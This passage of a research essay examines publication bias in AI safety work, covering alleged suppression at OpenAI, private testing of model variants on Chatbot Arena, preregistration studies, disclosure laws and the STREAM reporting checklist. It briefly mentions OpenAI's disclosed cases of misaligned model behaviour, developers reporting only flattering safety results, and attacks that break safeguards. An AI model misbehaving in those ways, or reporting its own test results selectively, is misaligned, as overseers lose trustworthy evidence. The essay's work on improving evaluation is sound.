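The allegations about OpenAI's economic research concern AI's effects on society more than the behaviour of its models, but they are relevant here because the company decides whether to publish both kinds of research. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 and now works at METR. In a farewell message, he wrote that his team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). WIRED broke the story, using four sources and internal documents, according to DigiconAsia's *Economist’s real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025). WIRED's sources said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about harms such as lost jobs.

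OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded the team's work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but, as a leading developer of AI, was expected to take responsibility for outcomes. OpenAI also brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own projects. When Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, left in 2024, he said under his own name that so many people reviewed the company's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*).

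A New York Times article by Jasmine Sun in spring 2026 was more specific. As Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, recounts, anonymous sources told her that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, had stopped or sidelined five lines of research:

- the environmental effects of AI
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the gap between urban and rural use
- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
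- long-run economic forecasts

Lehane told Sun that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". Sun's sources described a rule against publishing a problem before OpenAI had a solution. A former OpenAI policy researcher had said something similar the year before, for the essay on closed-door research. The two accounts support each other unless they came from the same person.

Saunders compares these projects with drug companies' unpublished trials, but the comparison holds only if OpenAI's researchers had obtained results. Stopping a project before it produces data leaves a question unanswered but does not bias the findings of other studies. Sun's sources apparently did not say how far each of the five projects had got. However, a rule against publishing unsolved problems would produce publication bias whenever researchers found one, because it would block that finding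 while allowing reassuring results to be published.

### Counting what the companies publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied the published record, collecting 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. An AI model identified 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they divided each paper's credit among its authors' institutions. They also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with high-risk uses of AI.

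| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Hallucination and other errors | 28 | 24 |

Only 4% of the companies' papers covered any of the high-risk areas in the search, compared with 6% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harms that could get it sued. Their figures for hallucination do not fit that explanation well. False answers also expose companies to lawsuits, yet companies published nearly as many papers on them as universities did, with less than half the total output. Companies may simply study the problems that annoy their customers.

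The counts by Strauss and colleagues also exclude system cards, the reports in which developers publish many of their own safety tests, including tests of persuasion. Those reports have gaps too, but leaving them out makes the companies look less interested in these risks than they are. Keyword searches will also miss some relevant papers.

The researchers found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. This is consistent with the tighter rules the Financial Times described, but Google had also merged its research groups and moved people towards its Gemini products, so it may have done less research worth publishing. A count of published papers cannot distinguish research a company withheld from research it never did.

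### Testing many versions and publishing one

Selective reporting can occur even when a company publishes its result. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and choose which one to make public. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

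A developer who does this will tend to report a score inflated by luck. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good, and that chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 will on average be about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version will appear about 20 points better than it is. The published knee-pain trials looked too good for much the same reason.

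LMArena replied that its testing policy was public and open to all developers, and that trying several versions to see which one people prefer is a normal way to improve a product. It also objected that Singh and colleagues' simulation ignored real differences in quality between versions. This objection is important because, if the true quality of the 27 versions varied by 20 points, the winner would score about 45 points above the average, with about 36 points due to better quality and only 9 due to luck. Collecting new votes on the chosen version would remove those 9 points.

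Even with new votes, readers would not know how many versions the developer had tried, and a rival that entered a single version would not have had the same chance of finding a good one. Chatbot Arena measures what people like, not safety, so this case does not prove that anyone has selected safety results in the same way. But safety researchers have at least as many researcher degrees of freedom, which are defensible choices they can vary until they get the result they want. They can change the wording of requests, the number of attempts, the model version and the rule for what counts as a harmful answer. A reader who sees one refusal rate usually cannot tell how many others the team calculated.

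### Late disclosure

Publication delays can mislead readers sooner in AI than in medicine because developers replace models quickly. A six-month embargo on a paper about a model's weaknesses may end after most users have moved to a newer version.

An incident involving OpenAI and a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, happened in June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in August, at least a month later, and notified the government on 10 September. Only the delay between discovery and notification, which lasted between ten days and about six weeks, was a decision about disclosure.

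That September OpenAI also published six other cases of unexpected behaviour by its models, and admitted that it had disclosed such cases less often than it would like (Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* dates them to the previous six months, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* dates the earliest to October. OpenAI described the six as an initial set, so they do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

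Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected incident. The company promises to publish straightforward cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve another organisation, as the Medicare incident did. The deadlines also cannot shorten the time it takes to notice an incident.

### Negative results that did appear

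Some AI safety teams do publish negative results. In March 2025, within weeks of the Financial Times article, Google DeepMind's interpretability team released *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. An SAE, or sparse autoencoder, splits a model's internal activity into many features, which researchers hope will correspond to recognisable ideas. The team tested whether these features could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. A much simpler classifier, trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better, and the team announced that it would give SAEs lower priority.

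Other groups were investing in the same method, so this result could save them months of work. Its publication also shows that Google DeepMind did not block every unfavourable finding. But the result reflected badly on a research technique, not on Gemini, so its publication does not contradict the former employees who said the company held back unflattering comparisons.

Anthropic's publications are a better test, because some reflect badly on its own product. Saunders cites one paper in which users regretted letting the company's model, Claude, make personal decisions for them. In another, junior engineers who used Claude's coding tool did not finish tasks much faster, and they understood the work less well when questioned afterwards. He points out that Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for candour, but a paper written partly for that reason still informs its readers. These examples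 show that unwelcome results can be published, but not how many others went unpublished.

### Reasons for not publishing

The essay on closed-door research suggests that innocent reasons probably explain most unpublished safety work. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team could spend making the next model safer, and much of the work is small engineering improvements that no journal would want. Early findings may also be wrong, and a false alarm could make people less likely to believe later warnings.

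A company may also withhold safety research out of self-interest. If it discovers an effective but expensive safety technique, it may prefer not to publish it because critics would ask why the company was not using it. It may also want to keep an advantage over its competitors. The essay cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) in which employees in the self-driving car industry described safety knowledge as a competitive edge. The interviews make this motive plausible for AI companies, but they are not evidence that AI companies have acted on it.

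AI safety researchers can bias the published record without intending to, as medical researchers did, if they find time to write up their successes but not the methods that had no effect.

Another concern, specific to AI, is that models trained on internet text might learn to misbehave partly from papers about misbehaving models. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment". If the risk is real, researchers have a reason to keep some results off the open web, but developers could also filter such papers out of the training data, and people could still read them.

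The risk of misuse is the best reason for secrecy, since instructions for defeating a model's safeguards help criminals as well as researchers. Withholding results for this reason also distorts the record most directly, because only successful attacks are dangerous to publish. Suppose 20 teams attack a safeguard and 8 break it. If 6 of those 8 don't publish and everyone else does, readers will see 2 successes in 14 attempts, or 14%, when the true rate was 40%. The six teams could correct this without helping attackers by reporting that they broke the safeguard but not how.

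## Registering AI safety experiments and requiring disclosure of results

An AI safety researcher who dislikes an experiment's result can often quietly repeat the experiment in minutes, whereas a medical researcher would need years and new patients to repeat a trial. Suppose a new training method does nothing to make a model refuse harmful requests, and each test of it costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Testing 20 wordings of the requests would cost $20 and take ten minutes. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 64%, by the same calculation as for a trial with many outcomes. The researcher could then describe a successful wording accurately in a paper without telling readers about the others.

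Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that the danger comes from combining low cost with many choices. Experiments on people involve many choices, but each extra version needs more participants. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. Experiments that treat AI models as participants are both cheap and flexible. Researchers can change the wording, the model version, the scoring rule, the randomness of the model's answers, how much it may write before answering, and how they handle refusals. Vaccaro writes mainly about behavioural experiments such as economic games and moral dilemmas, but safety evaluations involve the same choices.

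### One experiment, 2,430 versions

To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested AI models for anchoring, people's tendency to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen. She used nine models, three sets of background instructions, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. Together these make 2,430 versions of the experiment.

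She scored each version on an index where 0 means the anchor had no effect and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchor did. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ran from negative values, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore report that AI models share the human bias, that they lack it, or that they have the opposite one. They could even report the same result in three models from different companies, which would look like a check on the finding to readers who didn't know the three came from a group of nine.

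The full range probably exaggerates how far a careful researcher could shift the result and still defend it. Each version uses only one of the five questions, whereas most researchers would average them. Half of the versions differ from the other half only in the outlier rule, and some of the spread must reflect real differences between models. Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether AI models show anchoring. Still, someone who saw only one of the 2,430 results could not tell whether it was typical.

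### What the researcher would register

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for such experiments. The table applies it to an invented test of whether a new training method makes a model refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks.

| Field | What researchers must state | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact version and date of access, or the exact file for a downloadable model | Two copies of one model, trained with and without the method |
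| Settings | Randomness, limits on length and time, number of retries | Lowest randomness, 1,000 words, no retries |
| Prompts | The complete text, including background instructions and examples | All 200 requests, attached |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and models they tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis | 15 wordings tried on one older model |
| Main analysis | Primary outcome, statistical test and decision rule; which other analyses are exploratory | Difference in refusal rate; significant if p is below 0.05 |
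| Scoring | For an AI judge, its version, its instructions and what happens when it fails or judges disagree | One named judge; a person decides unclear cases |
| Exclusions | How they treat refused, blocked or garbled answers | Garbled answers count as non-refusals |
| Robustness checks | Every variant they will test, all of which they must report | The same requests in four other languages |
| Later stages | Rules for changing the design after a pilot | If both copies refuse over 90%, use the harder reserve set |
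| Sharing | Whether and where they will share answers, data and code | Everything except the harmful answers |
| Declaration | That data collection has not begun | Signed and dated |

The pilot history is the most important part of the entry, because the low cost of running tests encourages researchers to try many versions. Trying 15 wordings is a normal way to develop a test. But if the researchers kept the wording that best separated the two copies, the entry lets readers know to expect a smaller difference in a new test.

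It is also hard to verify that an experiment was registered before it was run. A trial's ethics approval and recruitment records help to show when it began, but an AI researcher could finish an experiment and register it a few hours later. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie on the form, but thinks that a dated public record makes lying riskier. The provider of a commercial model may have a log of when the requests arrived, which could settle a dispute about an outside researcher, but not about a developer testing its own model.

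According to Vaccaro, Horton and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that preregistration suits expensive experiments. When an experiment costs a dollar, they find it "hard to see what the benefit would be", and doubters can run their own version. Vaccaro replies that rerunning the published code reproduces only the version the researchers chose. Testing the alternatives would take money and time, and peer reviewers rarely do it. Outsiders also cannot rerun a test on a model that its developer has not released or has withdrawn.

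AI safety experiments cost little enough that researchers can register a whole set of models, wordings and settings, run every combination, and report all the results together. This would be too expensive in clinical trials. Researchers still have to choose the set, but they can no longer report only the results they prefer from it.

### A registered study of safety scores

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows what registration can do in a large safety study. Developers often test a model by asking it questions directly, but businesses may use it inside a scaffold, software that splits up tasks, gives the model tools or has it check its own work. Gringras asked whether models that answer safely when questioned directly still do so inside a scaffold.

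He registered his hypotheses, scoring rules and main analysis before collecting data. He then gave 2,617 test items to six models, directly and through three scaffolds, and collected 62,808 responses. The items tested for social bias, false beliefs, sycophancy (flattery of the user's opinions), and mistakes about which requests to refuse. He excluded 2,696 responses, mostly because the wrong model had answered, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

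Gringras also registered an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points, because a non-significant difference would not show that a scaffold was harmless. He would call a scaffold equivalent to direct questioning only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay between −2 and +2 points.

| Scaffold | Change in safe answers, in points | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons step by step and can use simple tools | −0.8 (−1.19 to −0.30) | Yes |
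| A second copy of the model criticises the answer | −0.8 (−1.37 to −0.28) | Yes |
| The model splits the question into parts and combines the answers ("map-reduce") | −7.3 (95% interval −8.1 to −6.4) | No |

If Gringras had chosen the margin after seeing these results, he could have reached almost any verdict. Neither of the first two scaffolds would have passed with a margin of 1 point, and all three would have passed with a margin of 10.

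Registering the margin did not make the average a good summary, because the effects differed between benchmarks. The critic scaffold lowered scores on the bias test by about 7.6 points and raised them on the test of false beliefs by 4.1, and these changes partly cancelled out in the average. When Gringras tested each scaffold on each of the four benchmarks, only 4 of the 12 comparisons met the 2-point standard. The overall result should therefore not reassure a company that cares about social bias.

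Even the 7-point loss seems to be partly an effect of the test format rather than a sign that map-reduce makes models less safe. Most of the tests were multiple choice, and the parts of the model working on sub-questions usually could not see the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on a sample of 200 items, four of the five models he retested regained between 40% and 91% of the loss, and the fifth regained none.

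### Changes that registration exposed

The registered study was supposed to measure sycophancy, but 500 of the items turned out to be factual questions about AI, such as whether a model uses a particular internal mechanism. These questions give a model no opportunity to flatter anyone, so Gringras relabelled them as a control that tests ordinary knowledge, which scaffolds should not affect, and reported their results separately. He added 500 real sycophancy items and recorded the change in an addendum to the registration.

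That was a reasonable fix, and readers can see that he made it. But an addendum protects less than the original entry, because data collection had already begun. Of four registered predictions about particular benchmarks, only the prediction that a critic would reduce sycophancy succeeded, with an improvement of 2.1 points. That prediction was tested on the replacement items. The paper also reports the three failed predictions, which he could easily have left out without the registration.

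The paper also lists where the study departed from its plan. Gringras added a sixth model, changed the main statistical method, and ran far fewer alternative analyses than he had promised. A configuration error halved the planned maximum length of the scaffolded answers. A follow-up experiment was meant to use new items but reused 600 from the main study, and he did not run its registered statistical tests. He therefore presents those results as descriptive.

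The most consequential departure was in how refusals were scored. The registration specified an AI judge, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword search. Gringras later returned to the registered judge and compared the two methods on five exploratory findings, four of which are in the table.

| Finding | Keyword search | Registered judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in refusals of harmless requests under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
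| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Intermediate steps that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |

Only the first finding was similar under both methods. The fifth, which sorted the models into three types, held for clear-cut requests but not for borderline ones. The keyword program could misclassify a long discussion of a request as partial compliance. A reader of the earlier paper might have found any of these results plausible, but the registration would have shown that the author had changed the scoring rule.

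A registered judge can still be wrong. A second AI judge gave the same verdict on about 95% of the responses it checked, but a third agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49) on a smaller sample from the same tests. Gringras acknowledges that scoring by people who did not know which model had answered would be a stronger check on some of his results. He also built much of the study's software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested. When he left that model out, the map-reduce loss shrank to 5.6 points but remained clear.

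Registration also doesn't catch programming mistakes. In a side experiment, a program looking for a one-letter answer recorded the word "I" in "I can determine that" as the model's choice. This mistake contributed to a 48-point gap between two scaffolds, which fell to 15 points when Gringras fixed the program. He found the mistake by reading the model's answers, which other people can do only if researchers share them.

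### A registry for AI safety experiments

Researchers can already register a study on general websites, as Gringras did. Reviewers would learn more from a registry that covered the whole field, because they could see which experiments never led to a paper. Scher sketches such a registry in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, but mostly argues against it. Researchers would submit their plans to a registry linked to a journal, and the journal would promise to publish the results whatever they were. Others could then avoid repeating failed experiments, and automated systems might eventually combine the findings of thousands of small studies.

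Scher has several doubts. Writing up failures takes time, and publishing them in a journal that few people respect brings little reward. A technique's failure means little if the team was incompetent, so somebody qualified would have to review the work, which might take time from better research. Companies would keep some experiments private. A registry might also draw attention to dangerous research, by listing it or by leaving a conspicuous gap. Scher concludes that the proposal "doesn't seem like a very good idea", and suggests that respected researchers speak up for negative results and that funders offer small grants for writing them up.

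Much of the burden comes from the journal, and a registry could work without one, as trial registries do. An AI experiment's code usually contains the model version, settings and prompts, so software could fill in much of the entry. The rest would still take work. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, cite research in which people who had preregistered studies said that preregistration could add stress and lengthen projects, though they recommended it overall.

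Weak studies are less of a problem if readers can examine them. Registering an experiment, like registering a clinical trial, does not certify its quality, and a reviewer can discount a clumsy test after reading its prompts. If editors want to set a standard, they should apply it to the plan, because judging a study's competence after seeing its results would create another source of publication bias.

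Sealed entries could address much of the worry about dangerous topics. A researcher would deposit the plan, and later the result, with a trusted third party, such as a government institute that tests AI models. The public would see only the date and a broad category. In the earlier example of 20 teams attacking a safeguard, the third party could publish the true success rate and keep the methods secret.

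Researchers could instead keep the plan themselves and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a word. When they release the plan, anybody can check that it matches the code. But a researcher could publish fingerprints of 20 different plans and reveal only the one that worked. A third party that held the plans could prevent this by counting them and asking about every missing result. It would need good security, because criminals would want to steal the dangerous methods in the plans, and the most hazardous details might have to stay with the researchers.

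Scher's point about private work is the hardest to address with a voluntary registry, because the option to seal an entry does not help if a company never registers its experiment.

### Who could require registration and disclosure

Medical journals made registration normal by refusing to publish unregistered trials. In 2025, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams reported that AI research venues did not require preregistration. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, held preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but they drew far fewer papers than the main conference. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams think a requirement would work only if publishers and reviewers agreed on it, much as medical editors had to act together.

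Vaccaro suggests that conferences begin by asking authors whether they preregistered a study and, if not, why not. Reviewers could also ask how many versions authors tried. Funders could go further and make registration a condition of a grant. These measures could reach university researchers, as well as company researchers who want to publish at a conference. But they would not cover most of a developer's own safety tests, because a company can publish a model report on its website without an editor's approval, or publish nothing.

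Governments can require disclosure of those tests by law. The table compares the American law on trial results with California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Question | US trial law | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
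|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer list each test in advance? | Yes, each trial and its outcomes | No, only a general framework for assessing risk | No, only a general framework |
| Which results must it disclose? | Every primary and secondary outcome, and harms | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk | The evaluations behind its assessment of the most serious risks |
| Who sees them? | Everyone | Everyone, with deletions for security and trade secrets | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
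| When? | Usually within a year of the last primary measurement | By the time it releases the model | Generally by the time it puts the model on the market |
| What is the maximum penalty? | About $10,000 a day, never yet imposed | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law. The AI rules have earlier deadlines than the trial law and allow larger penalties for a single violation. Early deadlines matter more for AI because developers replace their models quickly.

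The AI rules are much weaker on requiring developers to list tests in advance. If a developer runs ten versions of a test and summarises one, an official who reads the summary has no list of planned tests to compare it with. Misdescribing the tests might break the law, but an outsider would be unlikely to notice. The EU's AI Office could ask for more detail than the public sees, but it would first need to know what to ask for.

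The rules also leave developers much freedom in how they test. Gringras notes that neither the AI Act nor a draft American benchmark-testing standard requires developers to test a model with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. On matched sycophancy questions, the five models he compared gave acceptable answers 34% of the time in one format and 53% in the other. A developer could disclose the higher figure, describe the test truthfully and meet its deadline, and readers would still not know about the lower one.

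## Reporting standards and evidence reviews for AI safety evaluations

A developer can disclose a safety test and still leave out what readers need to interpret it. Suppose a company states in its model report (also called a system card or model card) that its model answered 54% of questions correctly on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The company concludes that the model could not help anyone make a biological weapon. Readers can't judge that conclusion without knowing how experts score on the same questions, how many questions there were, and how hard the company tried to get good answers out of the model.

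In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer a checklist for reporting such tests. They work at METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and several research centres, and they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. They cite CONSORT as a precedent and Merck's handling of the rofecoxib data as a warning.

### The STREAM checklist

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

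| Group | Criteria | What the report must give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test is about, the scores that would suggest it is present or absent, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to get the best performance |
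| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, or a reason for omitting them and another comparison |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | Conclusions about risk, what would have changed them, forecasts, time spent on the results before release, and disagreements |

Some criteria apply only to tests graded by people, and others only to tests graded by a model. A report gets half a point on a criterion if it gives the minimum information, and a full point if it also gives all or most of the rest.

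One of the threat criteria covers the score that would change a company's conclusion about a model. At a minimum, the company must state whether any score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. For full credit, it must give the threshold, justify it, and state whether it was chosen before or after the test was run. In the virology example, the company might have decided in advance that a score below 60% would rule out expert-level skill, because science students score about 60%.

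If the test had only 48 questions, the 95% confidence interval around the model's 54% score runs from about 40% to 68%. The model's true ability could therefore easily be above the threshold, even though the score looks reassuring. A company following STREAM would have to report both the number of questions and this uncertainty.

Another criterion requires the report to state what results would have changed the company's overall conclusion about risk, and whether the company had registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. It does not require preregistration, since a company that registered nothing can still get full credit by saying so.

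STREAM also requires companies to report what happened when they varied the test, for instance by giving the model extra tools, or to state that they did not try. McCaslin and colleagues hope this will discourage cherry-picking, and cite Rosenthal's file drawer paper in support. The requirement could expose a company that ran one test ten ways and published only the most flattering result. But STREAM applies only to the tests a company chooses to report, so a company could omit an entire test and still get a full score.

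Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as the methods that defeated a model's safeguards. STREAM lets a company withhold them from the public if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. The company's report then includes a statement from that body about what it saw. Medical journals have no close equivalent, because a trial's methods are rarely dangerous. Such a statement is better than nothing, but readers have to trust the outside body, which can vouch only for what the company showed it.

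Like CONSORT, STREAM covers how a test is reported, not how good it is, so a badly designed test can meet every criterion. The first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. For trials that measure how much a model helps people, McCaslin and colleagues refer researchers to CONSORT and SPIRIT.

### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what they reported without a checklist.

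Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, 8 of them fully. This combined count overstates how well each company reported, because it includes any criterion that at least one report met. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

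The companies often left out different things. For example, all three used versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Each could have improved its report by including what the others reported. No report included a sample question, a full account of how the testers had tried to get the best from the model, or specific results that would have overturned its conclusions.

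Two of the omissions could have misled readers about danger. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had answered a harder version, so that comparison favours the model.)

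In the o3 report, o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, which designed the test, asked them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that a reader of the report alone would have missed. SecureBio recommends this second method but published it only after the o3 report appeared, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

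Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports then available, so the average report was probably worse. All three graders had helped to write STREAM. They reduced the risk of unfair grading by discussing every judgement and inviting the companies to object, but independent graders might have been harsher or more lenient.

Reed and colleagues thought that model reports were becoming more detailed, and recommended repeating the STREAM grading on newer ones. Nobody seems to have published such a grading of 2026 reports. The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which graded companies on information sharing. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D−. Those grades cover much more than model reports, so they can't show whether the gaps Reed and colleagues found have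 closed.

Outside testers now fill some gaps by publishing their own results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how an OpenAI model performed in SecureBio's tests before release, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The results give readers some evidence of what the model could do if a user got past those filters.

Other reporting formats compete with STREAM. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary format to make evaluations easier to find and reproduce, and to make it easier to hold someone accountable for them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) proposes a 13-item checklist for academic studies that test a named model on a practical task. AI developers can still choose among many formats or use none, whereas medical journals could all endorse a single standard, CONSORT.

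### Auditing 100,000 published scores

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects scores that are already public and marks what is missing from them, instead of asking developers to fill in another form. In June 2026, its database had 101,955 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Developers had reported some of the results, and outside groups the rest.

To repeat a test, a researcher needs to know at least the model's temperature (how random its word choices are) and the maximum length of its answers. For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the researcher also needs to know the plan and limits of the test. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric for these details, and 96.5% lacked at least one. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outside group tested a model on the same benchmark, the outside groups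 reported 17% of the basic details on average and the developers reported none.

In the audit, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Among the pairs with several reporters, scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 7.2%, but where organisations had reported the same metric, they differed by that much in 94 of 181 cases (52%). The lower rate is probably misleading, because it seems to include many pairs with no scores on the same metric to compare.

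Some of the 52% disagreement rate must be due to chance, because the 5-point threshold doesn't account for sampling error. Suppose two groups test a model that would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and each uses a different set of 200 questions. Their scores will differ by more than 5 points over a quarter of the time, even if neither group makes a mistake.

Other disagreements may come from mixing up names. Reuel and colleagues checked a sample and found that their software had matched benchmark names correctly only 77% of the time. In their example of a large disagreement, one organisation reported a score of 21% for Llama 3.2 on a general knowledge test, and another reported 62%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

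The 96.5% figure may overstate the gap, because the software could have missed settings that papers do report. The database also leaves out some public results. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap this large, so it is safe to conclude that most published scores come without the information needed to check them. A score can be correct even if nobody recorded the temperature.

The audit cannot measure publication bias because its database contains only published scores. Reuel and colleagues include a field for a link to a preregistration, but none of the 635 benchmarks had one.

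### Expert reports and systematic reviews

Governments usually turn to the International AI Safety Report for an overview of the research. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the British government commissioned the 2026 edition, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it with support from staff at the UK AI Security Institute. The edition also had an advisory panel with members from the countries that took part in the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

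The report covers the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and experts choose which research to discuss. The exhaustive search of a systematic review would be impractical for a subject this broad. But readers can't easily tell whether a study was left out because it was weak, overlooked or inconvenient. An international panel can object to a slanted summary, although its members may not know about a missing study either.

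Systematic methods work in this field when the question is narrow. Reuel and colleagues based the design of their database on a preregistered review of recommendations for evaluating AI. They found 748 candidate papers and included 52. Two people extracted the recommendations independently and agreed closely on how to classify them. Reviewers could use the same methods to combine experiments if there were enough comparable ones.

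### Rating the evidence on novices in the laboratory

At least some experiments on whether language models help beginners do laboratory biology are comparable with one another. The largest public trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models. On the primary outcome, 5.2% of those with a model succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

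Those percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people with a model and 5 of 76 without one. With only nine successes, the trial provides little information about the size of any effect. The success rate was about 1 percentage point lower with a model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10 points lower to 7 points higher. In relative terms, the models could have cut the success rate by more than three quarters or nearly tripled it. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of finding a benefit only if the models raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%.

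Certainty ratings under GRADE, the system medical reviewers use, depend on what a government wants to know. The illustrative table assumes that few people dropped out and that an increase of 5 points would be worrying.

| Step | Did mid-2025 models help novices in this trial's tasks? | Would today's models help a novice make a weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High, because the trial was randomised | High, for the same reason |
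| Risk of bias | No change, because the researchers preregistered the trial and independent judges assessed the results | No change |
| Inconsistency | No change, because there is only one sizeable trial | No change |
| Indirectness | No change | Lower by two, because the models, the task and the people all differ |
| Imprecision | Lower by two, because the interval includes both a large benefit and a large drawback | Lower by two |
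| Publication bias | No change, though companies may have unpublished trials | No change |
| Certainty | Low | Very low |

The evidence is indirect for several reasons. For safety, researchers may ask participants to make something harmless that resembles a dangerous agent, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that the substitute may not be a close match. Volunteers may also be less determined or less patient than a terrorist. The most important reason is that newer models are more capable than the ones studied. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, scored higher on several benchmarks than any model it had previously tested.

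Benchmarks are quicker to run on new models, but they are indirect in another way, because they don't measure what beginners can achieve with a model's help. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. A beginner may still not know what to ask, or may understand the advice and make a mistake in carrying it out. The trial measured what beginners achieved, so it is better evidence on that point, but the models it used are now out of date.

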